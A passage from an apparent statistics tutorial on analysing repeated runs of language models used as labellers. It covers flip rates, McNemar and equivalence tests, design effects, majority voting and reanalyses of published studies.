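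Unstable labels make a real shift harder to detect. In the second column, a net shift of 40 labels among 120 flips gives a p-value of 0.0002. If the coin-tossing model produced 230 flips one way and 270 the other, the net shift would still be 40, but the p-value would be 0.07.

*Accuracy and reliability of Manus, ChatGPT, and Claude in case-based dental diagnosis* (Madfa, Alshammari and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example with older models. Three AI systems answered 117 multiple-choice questions about dental cases twice, ten days apart. ChatGPT, using GPT-4 Turbo, answered 74.4% correctly the first time and 76.9% the second. Eight answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, so 16% of the results changed, and kappa was 0.56. An exact McNemar test on these 19 changes gives a p-value of 0.65. Madfa and colleagues tentatively suggest that ChatGPT may have become more familiar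 with the prompt format, but a fair coin often splits 19 tosses at least that unevenly. The counts also leave out any switch from one wrong option to another.

A larger medical study has the same gap. Omar and colleagues gave nine models the same 100 medical cases five times each, and the answers to their four questions did not differ significantly between repetitions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that the answers for individual cases can still have flipped often while the overall distribution stayed the same.

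### Real changes that cancel out

Cancellation can also hide a real change in the model, such as an update that makes it more likely to call some replies condescending and less likely to call others that. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this kind of change for a medical model that makes yes/no decisions about patients. They shifted the probability of "yes" by 0.10 in every case, either upwards in all of them or upwards in some and downwards in others, and tested for a difference in the overall rate. With 300 cases, the test detected the uniform shift 94.4% of the time and the opposing shifts 5.2% of the time, which is about how often it would raise a false alarm if nothing had changed.

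The flip rate does not reveal such a change either. Let $p$ be the probability that a reply gets "yes" before the update and $q$ the probability afterwards. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the chance of a flip between one run before and one run after is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is ordinary inconsistency, averaged over the two versions. The update adds only the square of the change in probability. If a reply's probability of getting the label goes from 0.5 to 0.6, two runs of the old version give it different labels 50% of the time, and two runs of the new version do so 48% of the time. A run of the old version and a run of the new one differ 50% of the time, one percentage point above the 49% average. In the simulation, the flip rate was about 12% whether the shifts were uniform or opposing.

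To find opposing changes, the researcher needs several runs from before the update and several from after it. A regression can then include a separate change for each reply as well as a separate baseline. In `glmer`, this means comparing a regression that uses `(1 | item)` with one that uses `(1 + period | item)`, where `period` is before or after. The moral-dilemma study fitted a similar regression. With yes/no labels, the second regression can use only the default Laplace approximation, so ten runs in each period would be much safer than two or three.

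### When the run number is arbitrary

Suppose the model does not change, each call contains one reply, and every call starts a fresh session. The labels for a given reply are then independent draws from the same probabilities. Swapping the two labels for reply 17 between runs 1 and 2 would leave the data just as plausible, so there is no run effect to find, whether the model is almost perfectly consistent or chooses labels at random.

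If runs don't differ systematically, any significant effect of run is a false alarm. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who tests 18 combinations of model and prompt, as Gupta and colleagues did, has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm without a correction for multiple testing. It is then reasonable to leave run out of the regression, as Lopez and colleagues did with their 20 repeats of each medical case.

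The test is still useful for checking the assumption that nothing changed between runs. It can detect the following:

- **Version changes.** If the provider updates the model between run 1 and run 2, the run term includes any resulting shift in the overall rate.
- **Item order and shared prompts.** If several replies share a prompt and the researcher reorders or regroups them between runs, the overall rate can shift.
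- **Server conditions.** *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) describes what a provider may do under heavy load. It may shorten the input, send requests to a compressed copy of the model or sample from a smaller vocabulary. All of these save time and can lower the quality of the output.

Heavy use of a model's service does not always affect the results. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reran the same setup with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster on the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance stayed fairly stable.

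If the researcher suspects a particular cause, the regression should contain that cause instead of the run number. Suppose there are six runs, three at a busy hour and three at night. A term for run has five degrees of freedom, so the test statistic must exceed 11.07 to be significant at the 5% level. A term for time of day has one degree of freedom, so the threshold is 3.84. The second test is much more likely to detect a difference between the busy hour and night, and a significant result is easier to interpret.

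### Labels that move together

The run test treats every flip as a separate coin toss. This assumption fails when the labels within a run influence one another.

Suppose the model labels six replies per prompt, in the same groups in both runs, and a chance difference early in a prompt changes all six labels in the same direction. The 120 flips then come from 20 prompts. If 72 labels flip from no to yes and 48 from yes to no, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03. But 12 prompts moved one way and 8 the other, and a sign test on those 20 prompts gives a p-value of 0.50.

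In this extreme case, the ordinary test finds a significant difference about half the time when the runs do not really differ. Even if the flips move together only in pairs, it does so about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

A shuffling test corrects for this. The researcher picks prompts at random, swaps the run 1 and run 2 labels of all six replies in each, and recalculates the net shift. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a net shift at least as large as the real one. Sending one reply per prompt avoids the problem.

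The same correction does not work for a condition that affects a whole run, such as a temporary server fault. If the condition shifts every reply in one run slightly towards "yes", the run test correctly detects a difference between the two runs. But a researcher who has one run from before an update and one from after it may mistakenly attribute that difference to the update. Collecting more replies within the same two runs does not help, because it cannot separate the effect of the update from the effect of the condition.

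Only more runs can separate the effect of the update from ordinary variation between runs. The simplest method is to calculate the share of "yes" labels in each run and shuffle which runs count as "before" and "after". With three runs on each side there are 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four on each side there are 70, and the smallest is 0.03, so this method needs at least four runs on each side to reach the 5% threshold.

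Repeated measurements cause similar trouble in other comparisons. *CurveShift* (2026) tests whether newer AI models have improved specifically on hard tasks. Its likelihood-ratio statistic was about 85, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. But the same items and models appear repeatedly in the data, which makes the p-values too small, so the paper treats the p-value as secondary and bases its conclusions on a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of related observations.

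### Testing stability item by item

A more direct test of consistency uses each item's stability as the outcome variable. The researcher codes an item as stable if all runs gave it the same label and unstable otherwise, then tests which items are more likely to be stable.

In the earlier breakdown by type of reply, 80 of the 300 replies to complaints flipped, compared with 40 of the 700 replies to routine questions. These are the same 1,000 replies as in the "balanced flips" column above, where the run test gives a p-value of 1. The code below uses the table with one row per item and run, plus a column for the type of reply:

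```r
s <- aggregate(yes ~ item + type, data = d,
               FUN = function(x) length(unique(x)) == 1)
names(s)[3] <- "stable"

s0 <- glm(stable ~ 1,    data = s, family = binomial)
s1 <- glm(stable ~ type, data = s, family = binomial)
anova(s0, s1, test = "Chisq")
```

The first command reduces the table to one row per reply. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the type of reply is 79.3 with one degree of freedom, so the p-value is far below 0.001. The odds that a reply flips are six times as high for complaints as for other replies.

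Plain logistic regression is enough here because each reply appears only once. If the researcher compares several models or prompts, each reply appears once per model or prompt, and the regression needs a random intercept for each reply, since a borderline reply is likely to be unstable in all of them.

Like agreement, the share of stable items should be compared with chance. If a model gives "yes" at random with probability $p$, all three runs give an item the same label with probability $p^3 + (1-p)^3$. That is 25% for a coin toss, but 94% if the model calls a random 2% of the replies condescending in each run. A published share of stable items can also be converted into a flip rate. For yes/no labels in three runs, the flip rate is two-thirds of the share of unstable items, because two of the three pairs of runs disagree about every unstable item.

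On a rating scale, requiring identical ratings may be too strict. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, the median model gave identical answers across all repeats on 71% of prompts, and answers within one point of each other on 90%. The researcher should choose between exact agreement and agreement within one point before seeing the results.

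Coding by item can also show whether changing the prompt makes the labels less stable. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changes medical texts in ways that should not affect the clinical decision and records whether all annotators or models agree on each text before and after the change. It then applies McNemar's test to those two yes/no outcomes. To apply this to repeated runs, the researcher would label each reply three times with each prompt, then count the replies that are stable with only the first prompt and those that are stable with only the second.

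*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether changing position within the prompt flips more labels than plain reruns do. The comparison is sensible, but the formula from Bellibatlu and colleagues implies that it can miss small effects. If a new position changes the probability of a label by 0.1, it adds only about one percentage point to the flip rate.

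With many runs, coding each item as stable or unstable loses information. A reply with nine "yes" labels and one "no" counts as unstable, just like a reply with five of each. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead calculated the flip rate, the share of run pairs that disagreed. They had a Claude Haiku model make six yes/no decisions about each of 16 invented patients, and repeated everything ten times. The flip rate was 8.7% overall, but it ranged from 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs.

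The prompt gave criteria for the other decision but not for the one about controlled drugs, so the high flip rate for controlled drugs may partly reflect an unclear question. A researcher who finds one unstable label among several should check its definition before attributing the instability to the model. The model gave the same answer all ten times for 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, so the instability was limited to the other 21.

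Sixteen patients are too few to rank the decisions precisely. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an earlier version of their study as a warning. It had only four patients and a flip rate of 13.6%, and two of the six decisions seemed never to change. More runs on the same four patients would not have solved the problem, because stability varies so much from one patient to another.

### Stability in published studies

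Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, used item-level coding on seven models from 2023 and early 2024. This study is separate from the grammaticality test described earlier. The models answered 40 questions about very short texts. For example, one question asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy, given the text "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". Each question was asked three times with no limit on answer length and three times with an instruction to use one word. Each set of three answers counted as stable if all were "yes" or all were "no".

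The regression predicted stability from the language model, with a random intercept for each question. Including the language model improved the fit (χ²(6) = 21.4, p = 0.002). Stability ranged from 66% for Google's Bard to 83% for Falcon, or flip rates of about 23% and 11%. Answers were also more stable in the one-word setting (χ²(1) = 5.16, p = 0.023). Dentella and colleagues conclude that even Bard was not answering entirely at random, because it was stable significantly more than half of the time. Three coin tosses all match only a quarter of the time, so Bard was further above chance than the comparison with half implies.

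They also asked 400 people the same questions, with each person answering 20 questions three times. According to the regression, a typical person gave three matching answers about 91% of the time when answers could be any length, compared with about 71% for the models. With one-word answers, the figures were about 90% and 80%. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

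In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) translated the questions into 11 more languages and tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 against 40 native speakers of each language. To match the number of people, they ran each model 40 times per language and treated each run as a participant. Every run contained each question three times. The difference in stability between the models and people varied strongly by language (χ²(33) = 639.73, p < 0.001).

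Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 were generally more stable than the native speakers. Grok-3 was more stable in nine languages and about equal in the other three. DeepSeek-V3 was more stable in seven, about equal in four and less stable in Greek. GPT-4o was less stable than the native speakers in most languages. The models ran at their default temperatures, so the providers' settings may explain part of the difference between them.

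Stable answers were often wrong. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 was more stable than the native speakers but answered only 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% for people.

Moskvina and colleagues counted three answers as stable if all three were correct or all three were incorrect, and they scored answers like "unclear" as incorrect. A model that answered "no", "unclear" and "no" when the correct answer was "yes" therefore counted as stable. The 40 runs of a model are less informative than 40 people. If the calls are independent and the model does not change, the runs differ only by chance, and they all repeat the same 40 questions. The regression has a random intercept for each question, but it does not account for questions that are unusually hard for one particular model. If some questions are, the p-values are too small for conclusions about how the models would handle new questions.

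*Knowing Is Not Telling* applies the same idea to newer models at temperature zero. Its yes/no questions cover nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border, such as whether two groups share a festival. The 331 stable questions, out of 396, were spread unevenly across the four combinations of model and language:

| Model and language | Stable questions (of 99) | Share |
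|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 97 | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.1, Chinese | 89 | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, English | 74 | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Chinese | 71 | 71.7% |

The overall share of 83.6% does not describe any of the four conditions well. In a plain logistic regression on these counts, the likelihood-ratio statistic is about 33 for the model and 2.2 for the language, each with one degree of freedom. The models therefore clearly differ, but the difference between the languages could be chance (p = 0.13). A random intercept for each question would make the comparison more precise, but fitting one requires the individual answers.

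The instability matters because the study groups open-ended descriptions of the communities by whether the model answered a matching yes/no question correctly. The descriptions were scored from 4 to 12 for how well they represented cross-border identity, and the averages were nearly the same, at 8.50 after a correct answer and 8.35 after an incorrect one. If some answers are nearly random, some descriptions end up in the wrong group, which pulls the two averages together. This could have hidden a difference for DeepSeek-V3.2. It is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.1, whose answers were much more stable. GPT-5.1's averages, 8.99 and 8.59, did not differ significantly either, although only 18 of its descriptions followed an incorrect answer.

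## When a very large sample makes a tiny difference significant

A comparison of runs can produce a tiny p-value for a very small difference. Sometimes the difference is real and the sample is large enough for the test to detect it, so the researcher has to judge whether the difference matters in practice. In other cases the analyst has counted repeated calls to the model as separate observations, so the sample is much smaller than it looks and the p-value is wrong. People often confuse the two cases because both produce a long table and a tiny p-value.

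### A real shift of 0.3 points

Suppose a model labels 100,000 customer-support replies as condescending or not, in two runs:

| | Run 2: yes | Run 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: yes | 35,000 | 850 | 35,850 |
| Run 1: no | 1,150 | 63,000 | 64,150 |
| Total | 36,150 | 63,850 | 100,000 |

The runs agree on 98% of the replies, and kappa is 0.96. The share of "yes" labels rises by 0.3 percentage points, from 35.85% to 36.15%. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the 1,150 flips to "yes" and 850 flips to "no" is 45.2, and the p-value is about 2 in 100 billion.

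In the earlier table of 1,000 replies, 80 labels flipped one way and 40 the other, so the share of "yes" rose by 4 points. That is thirteen times the change here, yet the p-value was 0.0002, about ten million times as large. Ranking the two results by p-value would make the smaller change look more serious.

The sample size accounts for the reversal. This is the same 0.3-point shift, with the same 2% flip rate, in samples of four sizes:

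| Items | Flips (no to yes, yes to no) | 95% interval for the shift, in points | p-value (McNemar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 23, 17 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 115, 85 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 1,150, 850 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 11,500, 8,500 | 0.27 to 0.33 | about 10⁻⁹⁹ |

As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around 0.3, which is useful, but the p-value approaches zero and gives no further information about the size of the shift. With 2,000 flips, a net shift of only 88 labels in 100,000 is significant at the 5% level.

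Statisticians have long warned that a very large sample can make a tiny difference significant, and large medical databases have made the warning more urgent. *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research* points out that a large enough sample will push the p-value below any threshold. *Use of the p-values as a size-dependent function to address practical differences* observes that tests on big laboratory datasets nearly always find a difference between group averages, but researchers want to know whether the difference is interesting. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, say the question changes from whether researchers can find an effect to "is it worth finding?"

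Yoo and Ioannidis simulated two groups whose true averages differed by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect. They ran 300 t-tests at each sample size in a range from 100 to 9,000. The p-values fell steadily as the sample grew, although the true difference stayed the same. They also simulated a regression with ten predictors and either 1,000 or a million observations. With 1,000, only the strongest effects were consistently highly significant. With a million, trivial effects looked nearly as convincing as important ones. So did predictors that had no effect but shared a hidden cause with the outcome.

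With 100,000 items, the test for a difference between runs will also detect small faults in the study. If a slightly different script extracted the labels in run 2 and misread one reply in 500 as "yes", the "yes" rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. The difference between the runs would be highly significant even though the model had not changed.

Most research compares groups that are never exactly alike, such as two hospitals or two groups of patients, so a large enough sample will always show a difference between them. But two runs of an unchanged model, with one reply per call, can have exactly the same underlying rate. A p-value of 2 in 100 billion is therefore good evidence that something changed between the runs, though it does not make 0.3 points a large difference.

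Published work on language models also reports tiny differences that are statistically significant. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had a Gemini 3.0 model score 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on a scale from 1 to 5. To check whether the judge favoured models of its own generation, Keough compared their scores with those of the other models. The judge scored its own generation 0.057 points higher, meaning slightly more sycophantic, with a p-value of 0.01. For comparison, one direct instruction not to agree with false premises lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16. Keough uses the small difference only to argue that the judge shows no self-preference, and it supports little more than that. The judge may have been harsher on its own generation, or those models may really be a little more sycophantic, and this comparison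 cannot separate the two explanations.

### 225,000 rows from 30 abstracts

Repeated calls take little time or money, so a small study can quickly produce a very large dataset. In *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model*, von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 favored medical abstracts from famous universities. They paired each of 30 abstracts with each of 30 universities, of which ChatGPT had named ten as top-tier, ten as mid-tier and ten as low-tier. They sent each of the 900 combinations to the model 250 times and recorded whether it accepted the abstract, which gave 225,000 decisions.

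GPT-3.5 accepted 38.4% of the abstracts with a top-tier university, 37.5% with a mid-tier one and 36.7% with a low-tier one. These differences are highly significant in a test that treats all 225,000 decisions as separate observations.

Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, reanalysed the data. They compared plain logistic regression with a mixed logistic regression that had random intercepts for the abstract and for the university:

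| Compared with mid-tier | Plain regression: odds ratio (95% interval) | p | Mixed regression: odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06) | < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22) | 0.27 |
| Low-tier | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) | 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07) | 0.36 |

The estimates moved slightly further from 1, for the same reason that the odds ratio in the earlier example was 2.0 for a single reply and 1.19 for the whole collection. The uncertainty changed much more, and the interval for top-tier universities became more than six times as wide.

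The intraclass correlation was 0.69. By the standard formula, derived in the next part, 250 repeats of one combination carry as much information as 1.45 independent ones, so the 225,000 rows are equivalent to about 1,300 independent decisions. Gallo and colleagues also calculated the chance of detecting a real difference of five percentage points, starting from an acceptance rate of 35%. It was practically 100% if every row was treated as independent and 33% after correcting for the correlation.

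They accurately describe the result as no evidence of bias, but it is not evidence that bias is absent. The interval still includes an odds ratio of 1.22. By a rough conversion, the data are compatible with a top-tier acceptance rate anywhere from 0.7 percentage points lower than the mid-tier rate to 2.7 points higher.

The published figures also suggest that differences between universities did more to overturn the result than the 1.45 did. The interval widened mainly because the mixed regression also let universities within a tier differ from one another, and there were only ten in each tier. Adding this second random intercept raised the log-likelihood from −90,786 to −90,531, a large improvement. Every abstract appeared with universities from all three tiers, so an abstract that GPT-3.5 favored raised the rate of each tier equally. By my own arithmetic, a random intercept for the abstract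 alone would probably have left the top-tier result highly significant. Gallo and colleagues say that a proper power calculation would have led the original team to include more abstracts, but more universities would probably have helped more.

### Are repeated answers independent?

According to Gallo and colleagues, the original team replied that repeated answers might count as independent samples because these models are so complex and random. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* also describes trials from one model as "intrinsically independent" because the model has no memory between them.

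If each call starts a fresh session, the 250 decisions on one combination are independent of one another, and together they give a precise estimate of the probability of acceptance for that combination. But each combination has its own probability. Suppose GPT-3.5 accepts one abstract 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. After 250 calls on each, the researcher knows those two probabilities to within a few points but knows almost nothing about a third abstract.

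If all 225,000 decisions were independent draws with about a 37.5% chance of acceptance, 250 calls on any one combination would give an acceptance rate between about 31% and 44% in 95% of cases. An intraclass correlation of 0.69 is incompatible with that, so many of the combinations must have been accepted nearly always or nearly never.

So the right sample size depends on the claim. The 225,000 rows are fair evidence that GPT-3.5 accepted these 30 abstracts slightly more often when they carried these ten university names. That claim is only about fixed prompts, and it belongs under the previous heading, as a real difference of 0.9 points. The broader claim that language models favour prestigious universities in peer review covers abstracts and universities that nobody tested, and the evidence for it is only 30 abstracts and ten universities per tier. Most readers would take the study to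 be about the broader claim.

The paper on downplayed abilities agrees with Gallo and colleagues more than its wording suggests. It limits its confidence intervals to the same model under identical conditions, and it favors varying the prompts over sampling one prompt many times.

### What N repeats are worth

The formula for the effective sample size takes a few lines to derive. Suppose an item has $N$ labels, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

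$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent labels would have a variance of $\sigma^2/N$. The factor in brackets, which statisticians call the *design effect*, is how much the correlation inflates it. The number of independent labels that would give the same variance is therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With 250 repeats and a correlation of 0.69, this is 250/172.8, or 1.45. As $N$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$ and never passes it:

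| Correlation between repeats | 3 repeats | 10 repeats | 250 repeats | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.69 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

Survey and medical researchers know from sampling people in groups that measuring more people from the same group can add little information. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients of a practice are identical and measuring more than one of them adds nothing.

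In the running example, two runs over 1,000 replies, with 60 flips each way, give 2,000 labels, 36% of them "yes". The correlation between the two labels of a reply is 0.74. This correlation equals kappa when both runs have the same rate of "yes". Each pair of labels gives as much information as 1.15 independent labels, so the effective sample size is about 1,150. The 95% margin for the share of condescending replies is ±2.8 percentage points, whereas treating the 2,000 labels as independent would give ±2.1. More runs on the same 1,000 replies could only bring the margin down to ±2.6.

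The formula needs the correlation between the labels themselves. A mixed logistic regression gives the item's share of variation on the log-odds scale, which is a higher number. In a similar table of 1,000 replies, that share was 92%, while the correlation between the labels was 0.74. The 0.69 in the reanalysis comes from a mixed logistic regression, so the correlation between the decisions was probably nearer 0.5. The 250 repeats would then carry as much information as about 2 independent decisions instead of 1.45, which hardly affects the argument.

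*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) applies the correction to newer models. Żatuchin asked each of four models 120 questions, such as who the best estate agent in a given city is, five times and checked whether each answer named a person. Answers to the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per question, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. Żatuchin works for a company that sells services related to AI visibility.

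One comparison was no longer significant after the correction. Nine questions existed both in English and in a local language, and the models named someone in 66 of 180 English answers and 28 of 180 translated ones. Treating the 360 answers as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007. The corrected p-value is 0.074, and a shuffling test on the nine pairs of questions gives 0.095. The 21-point gap may well be real, but nine questions are too few to establish it.

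### When the correlation helps

Dividing the sample size by the design effect is not always right. Żatuchin did not apply the correction to comparisons between models, because all four models answered every question. A question that tends to elicit names does so from all four, so comparing the models within each question removes that source of variation.

*Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) covers medical trials that compare two groups of patients across several hospitals, and shows when correlation within hospitals reduces precision and when it improves precision. The design effect is $1 + (S-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $S$ measures how unevenly the two groups are spread over the hospitals. If every hospital has the same mix of both groups, $S$ is close to zero and the design effect is below 1, which means a gain in precision. If each hospital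 treats only one group, $S$ is large. In an example with ten hospitals and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect was 0.91 for a fairly even spread, 1.48 for an uneven one and 4.28 when each hospital treated only one group.

Two runs over the same replies form matched pairs, the most favourable case, with a design effect of $1-\rho$. In the running example the design effect is 0.26, so pairing the runs cuts the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.1.

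The same 2,000 labels therefore give about as much information as 1,150 independent labels for estimating the share of condescending replies, but far more than 2,000 independent labels would for testing whether the runs differ. A mixed regression with the right random effects handles both cases. An analyst who divides the sample size by the design effect by hand has to check which of the two questions the analysis addresses.

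### Ten ratings and the majority vote

Researchers often repeat a call to take a majority vote, on the theory that errors cancel out. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how far this is true. Seven open models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether an answer to a reasoning problem agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated 250 human-labelled items ten times with each of three prompts at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgements.

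They calculated the correlation separately for items whose answer was right and items whose answer was wrong, so that it reflects a model's tendency to repeat the same mistake on the same item. On the 150 items of the easier set, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on model and prompt. Ten ratings therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and a standard error that treated the ten as independent would typically be about 2.7 times too small. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size. With the standard prompt, the highest value came from a model with 1 billion parameters and the next highest from one with 26 billion.

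Twenty ratings would hardly be better than ten. For the least correlated model with the standard prompt, the formula gives an effective sample size of 1.81 for ten ratings, 1.89 for twenty and 1.99 for an unlimited number. The last two figures are extrapolations, because Zhang and Martinez collected only ten ratings. They warn that their numbers come from one task at one temperature and may not apply to other tasks or to commercial models.

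They then simulated a vote. In the simulation 30% of items are truly positive, the model wrongly accepts 15% of the negatives and wrongly rejects 10% of the positives, and ten ratings decide each item:

| Correlation between repeats | Accuracy of one rating | Accuracy of a majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
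| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Majority voting removes nearly all errors when they are independent, but few or none at the correlations that Zhang and Martinez measured. Wang and Wang found that combining three to five runs makes labels more repeatable. Voting can also make a label wrong more often. If a model wrongly calls a blunt but polite reply condescending 95% of the time, a majority of three runs will be wrong 99.3% of the time.

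Treating the repeats as independent also distorts estimates of how often the model errs. A common method, the binomial latent class model, infers the error rates from repeated ratings without human labels. It assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted on each rating. If that chance is 15%, the probability of accepting a wrong answer ten times in a row is about 6 in a billion, so the method treats ten acceptances as proof that the answer was right. Across the 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set, it underestimated the total error rate every time, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the true value.

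Zhang and Martinez replace it with a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each item its own probability of acceptance and adds one parameter for the correlation. On the easier items, the new 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value about 90% of the time. They were about twelve times as wide as before, spanning 53 percentage points on average, which reflects how little repeated ratings reveal about errors. The model needs at least five ratings per item to estimate the correlation. When it separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, human labels on a small sample are more useful than further ratings.

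Rewording the prompt usually adds more evidence than repeating it. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, the intraclass correlation of a single answer across repeats was 0.93 for the median model. The study's main results, the differences between how models rated humans and AI, correlated at 0.98 between odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats but at only 0.53 between prompt wordings. Answers to different prompts can still be correlated, though. Gallo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 in an earlier dataset of theirs that used five prompting strategies instead of plain repeats. Adding new items is still the surest way to gain evidence about items in general.

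### Testing whether a difference is small enough

None of this helps with the table of 100,000 replies, whose p-value is correct. What that table needs is the size of the difference and a decision about whether it matters. The 95% interval for the shift between two runs is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the two counts of flips and $n$ is the number of items. For the large table it runs from 0.21 to 0.39 points. For the running example with 60 flips each way, it is 0 ± 2.1 points.

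An *equivalence test* formalizes this decision. The researcher sets an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference to treat as negligible, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) criticizes researchers' frequent use of a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent. He recommends *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. One tests whether the difference is above the lower margin, and the other tests whether it is below the upper margin. If both are significant at 5%, the researcher can call the runs equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins.

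Take a margin of one point. In the large table the standard error is 0.045 points, so the observed shift of 0.3 is about 16 standard errors below the upper margin and 29 above the lower one. It passes easily. In the running example the standard error is 1.1 points, and the shift of zero is less than one standard error from either margin. The p-value of the equivalence test is 0.18, so it fails. In R:

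```r
n <- 100000; up <- 1150; down <- 850; margin <- 0.01

d  <- (up - down) / n
se <- sqrt(up + down - (up - down)^2 / n) / n

d + c(-1.96, 1.96) * se                                  # 95% interval
max(pnorm((d - margin) / se), pnorm((-d - margin) / se)) # TOST p-value
```

Here are those two results beside two others:

| Flips (no to yes, yes to no) | Shift and 95% interval, in points | p for a difference | Within one point? |
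|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 and 850 in 100,000 | 0.3 (0.21 to 0.39) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |
| 60 and 60 in 1,000 | 0 (−2.1 to 2.1) | 1 | Not shown |
| 80 and 40 in 1,000 | 4 (1.9 to 6.1) | 0.0002 | No |
| 600 and 600 in 10,000 | 0 (−0.7 to 0.7) | 1 | Yes |

Only the first and third rows are statistically significant, and only the first and fourth are equivalent. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology study that ran both kinds of test, describes effects that are both significant and equivalent as "simply too small to care about". The second row is neither, so 1,000 replies were too few for a conclusion. The fourth row has the same 12% flip rate as the second, but it passes the equivalence test because it has ten times as many items. The 1,200 changed labels do not count in that test, so a report should give the flip rate beside it.

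The number of items that a researcher needs follows from the flip rate $f$ and the margin $m$. If the runs truly have the same rate, about $8.6f/m^2$ items give an 80% chance of passing:

| | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate 2% | 1,700 | 430 | 190 |
| Flip rate 12% | 10,300 | 2,600 | 1,100 |

With three runs, the researcher tests each of the three pairs and calls the runs equivalent only if all three pass. Because every pair must pass, the p-values need no correction for multiple testing. If some replies shared a prompt, the standard error must again come from resampling whole prompts.

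### Where the margin comes from

Whether a difference counts as negligible depends on the margin, the largest difference the researcher is willing to ignore, so the researcher has to set it before seeing the runs. Someone who has already seen an interval of 0.21 to 0.39 could choose a margin of 0.4 to make the difference count as negligible.

The best basis for deciding how large a difference matters is its practical consequence. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with lower back pain who mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. They report feeling "slightly better" instead of the same when the mark changes by 9 millimetres. For labels, the difference between runs can be compared with the effect that the study is trying to measure. For example, a company might expect a training course to reduce condescending replies by 5 percentage points, and plan to label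 one batch before the course and one after. A shift of 1 point between runs would distort the estimated reduction by a fifth, which is perhaps the most one could tolerate, and a shift of 0.3 points would distort it by 6%. If the expected reduction were only half a point, a 0.3-point shift would distort the estimate by 60%, too much for the study to be useful.

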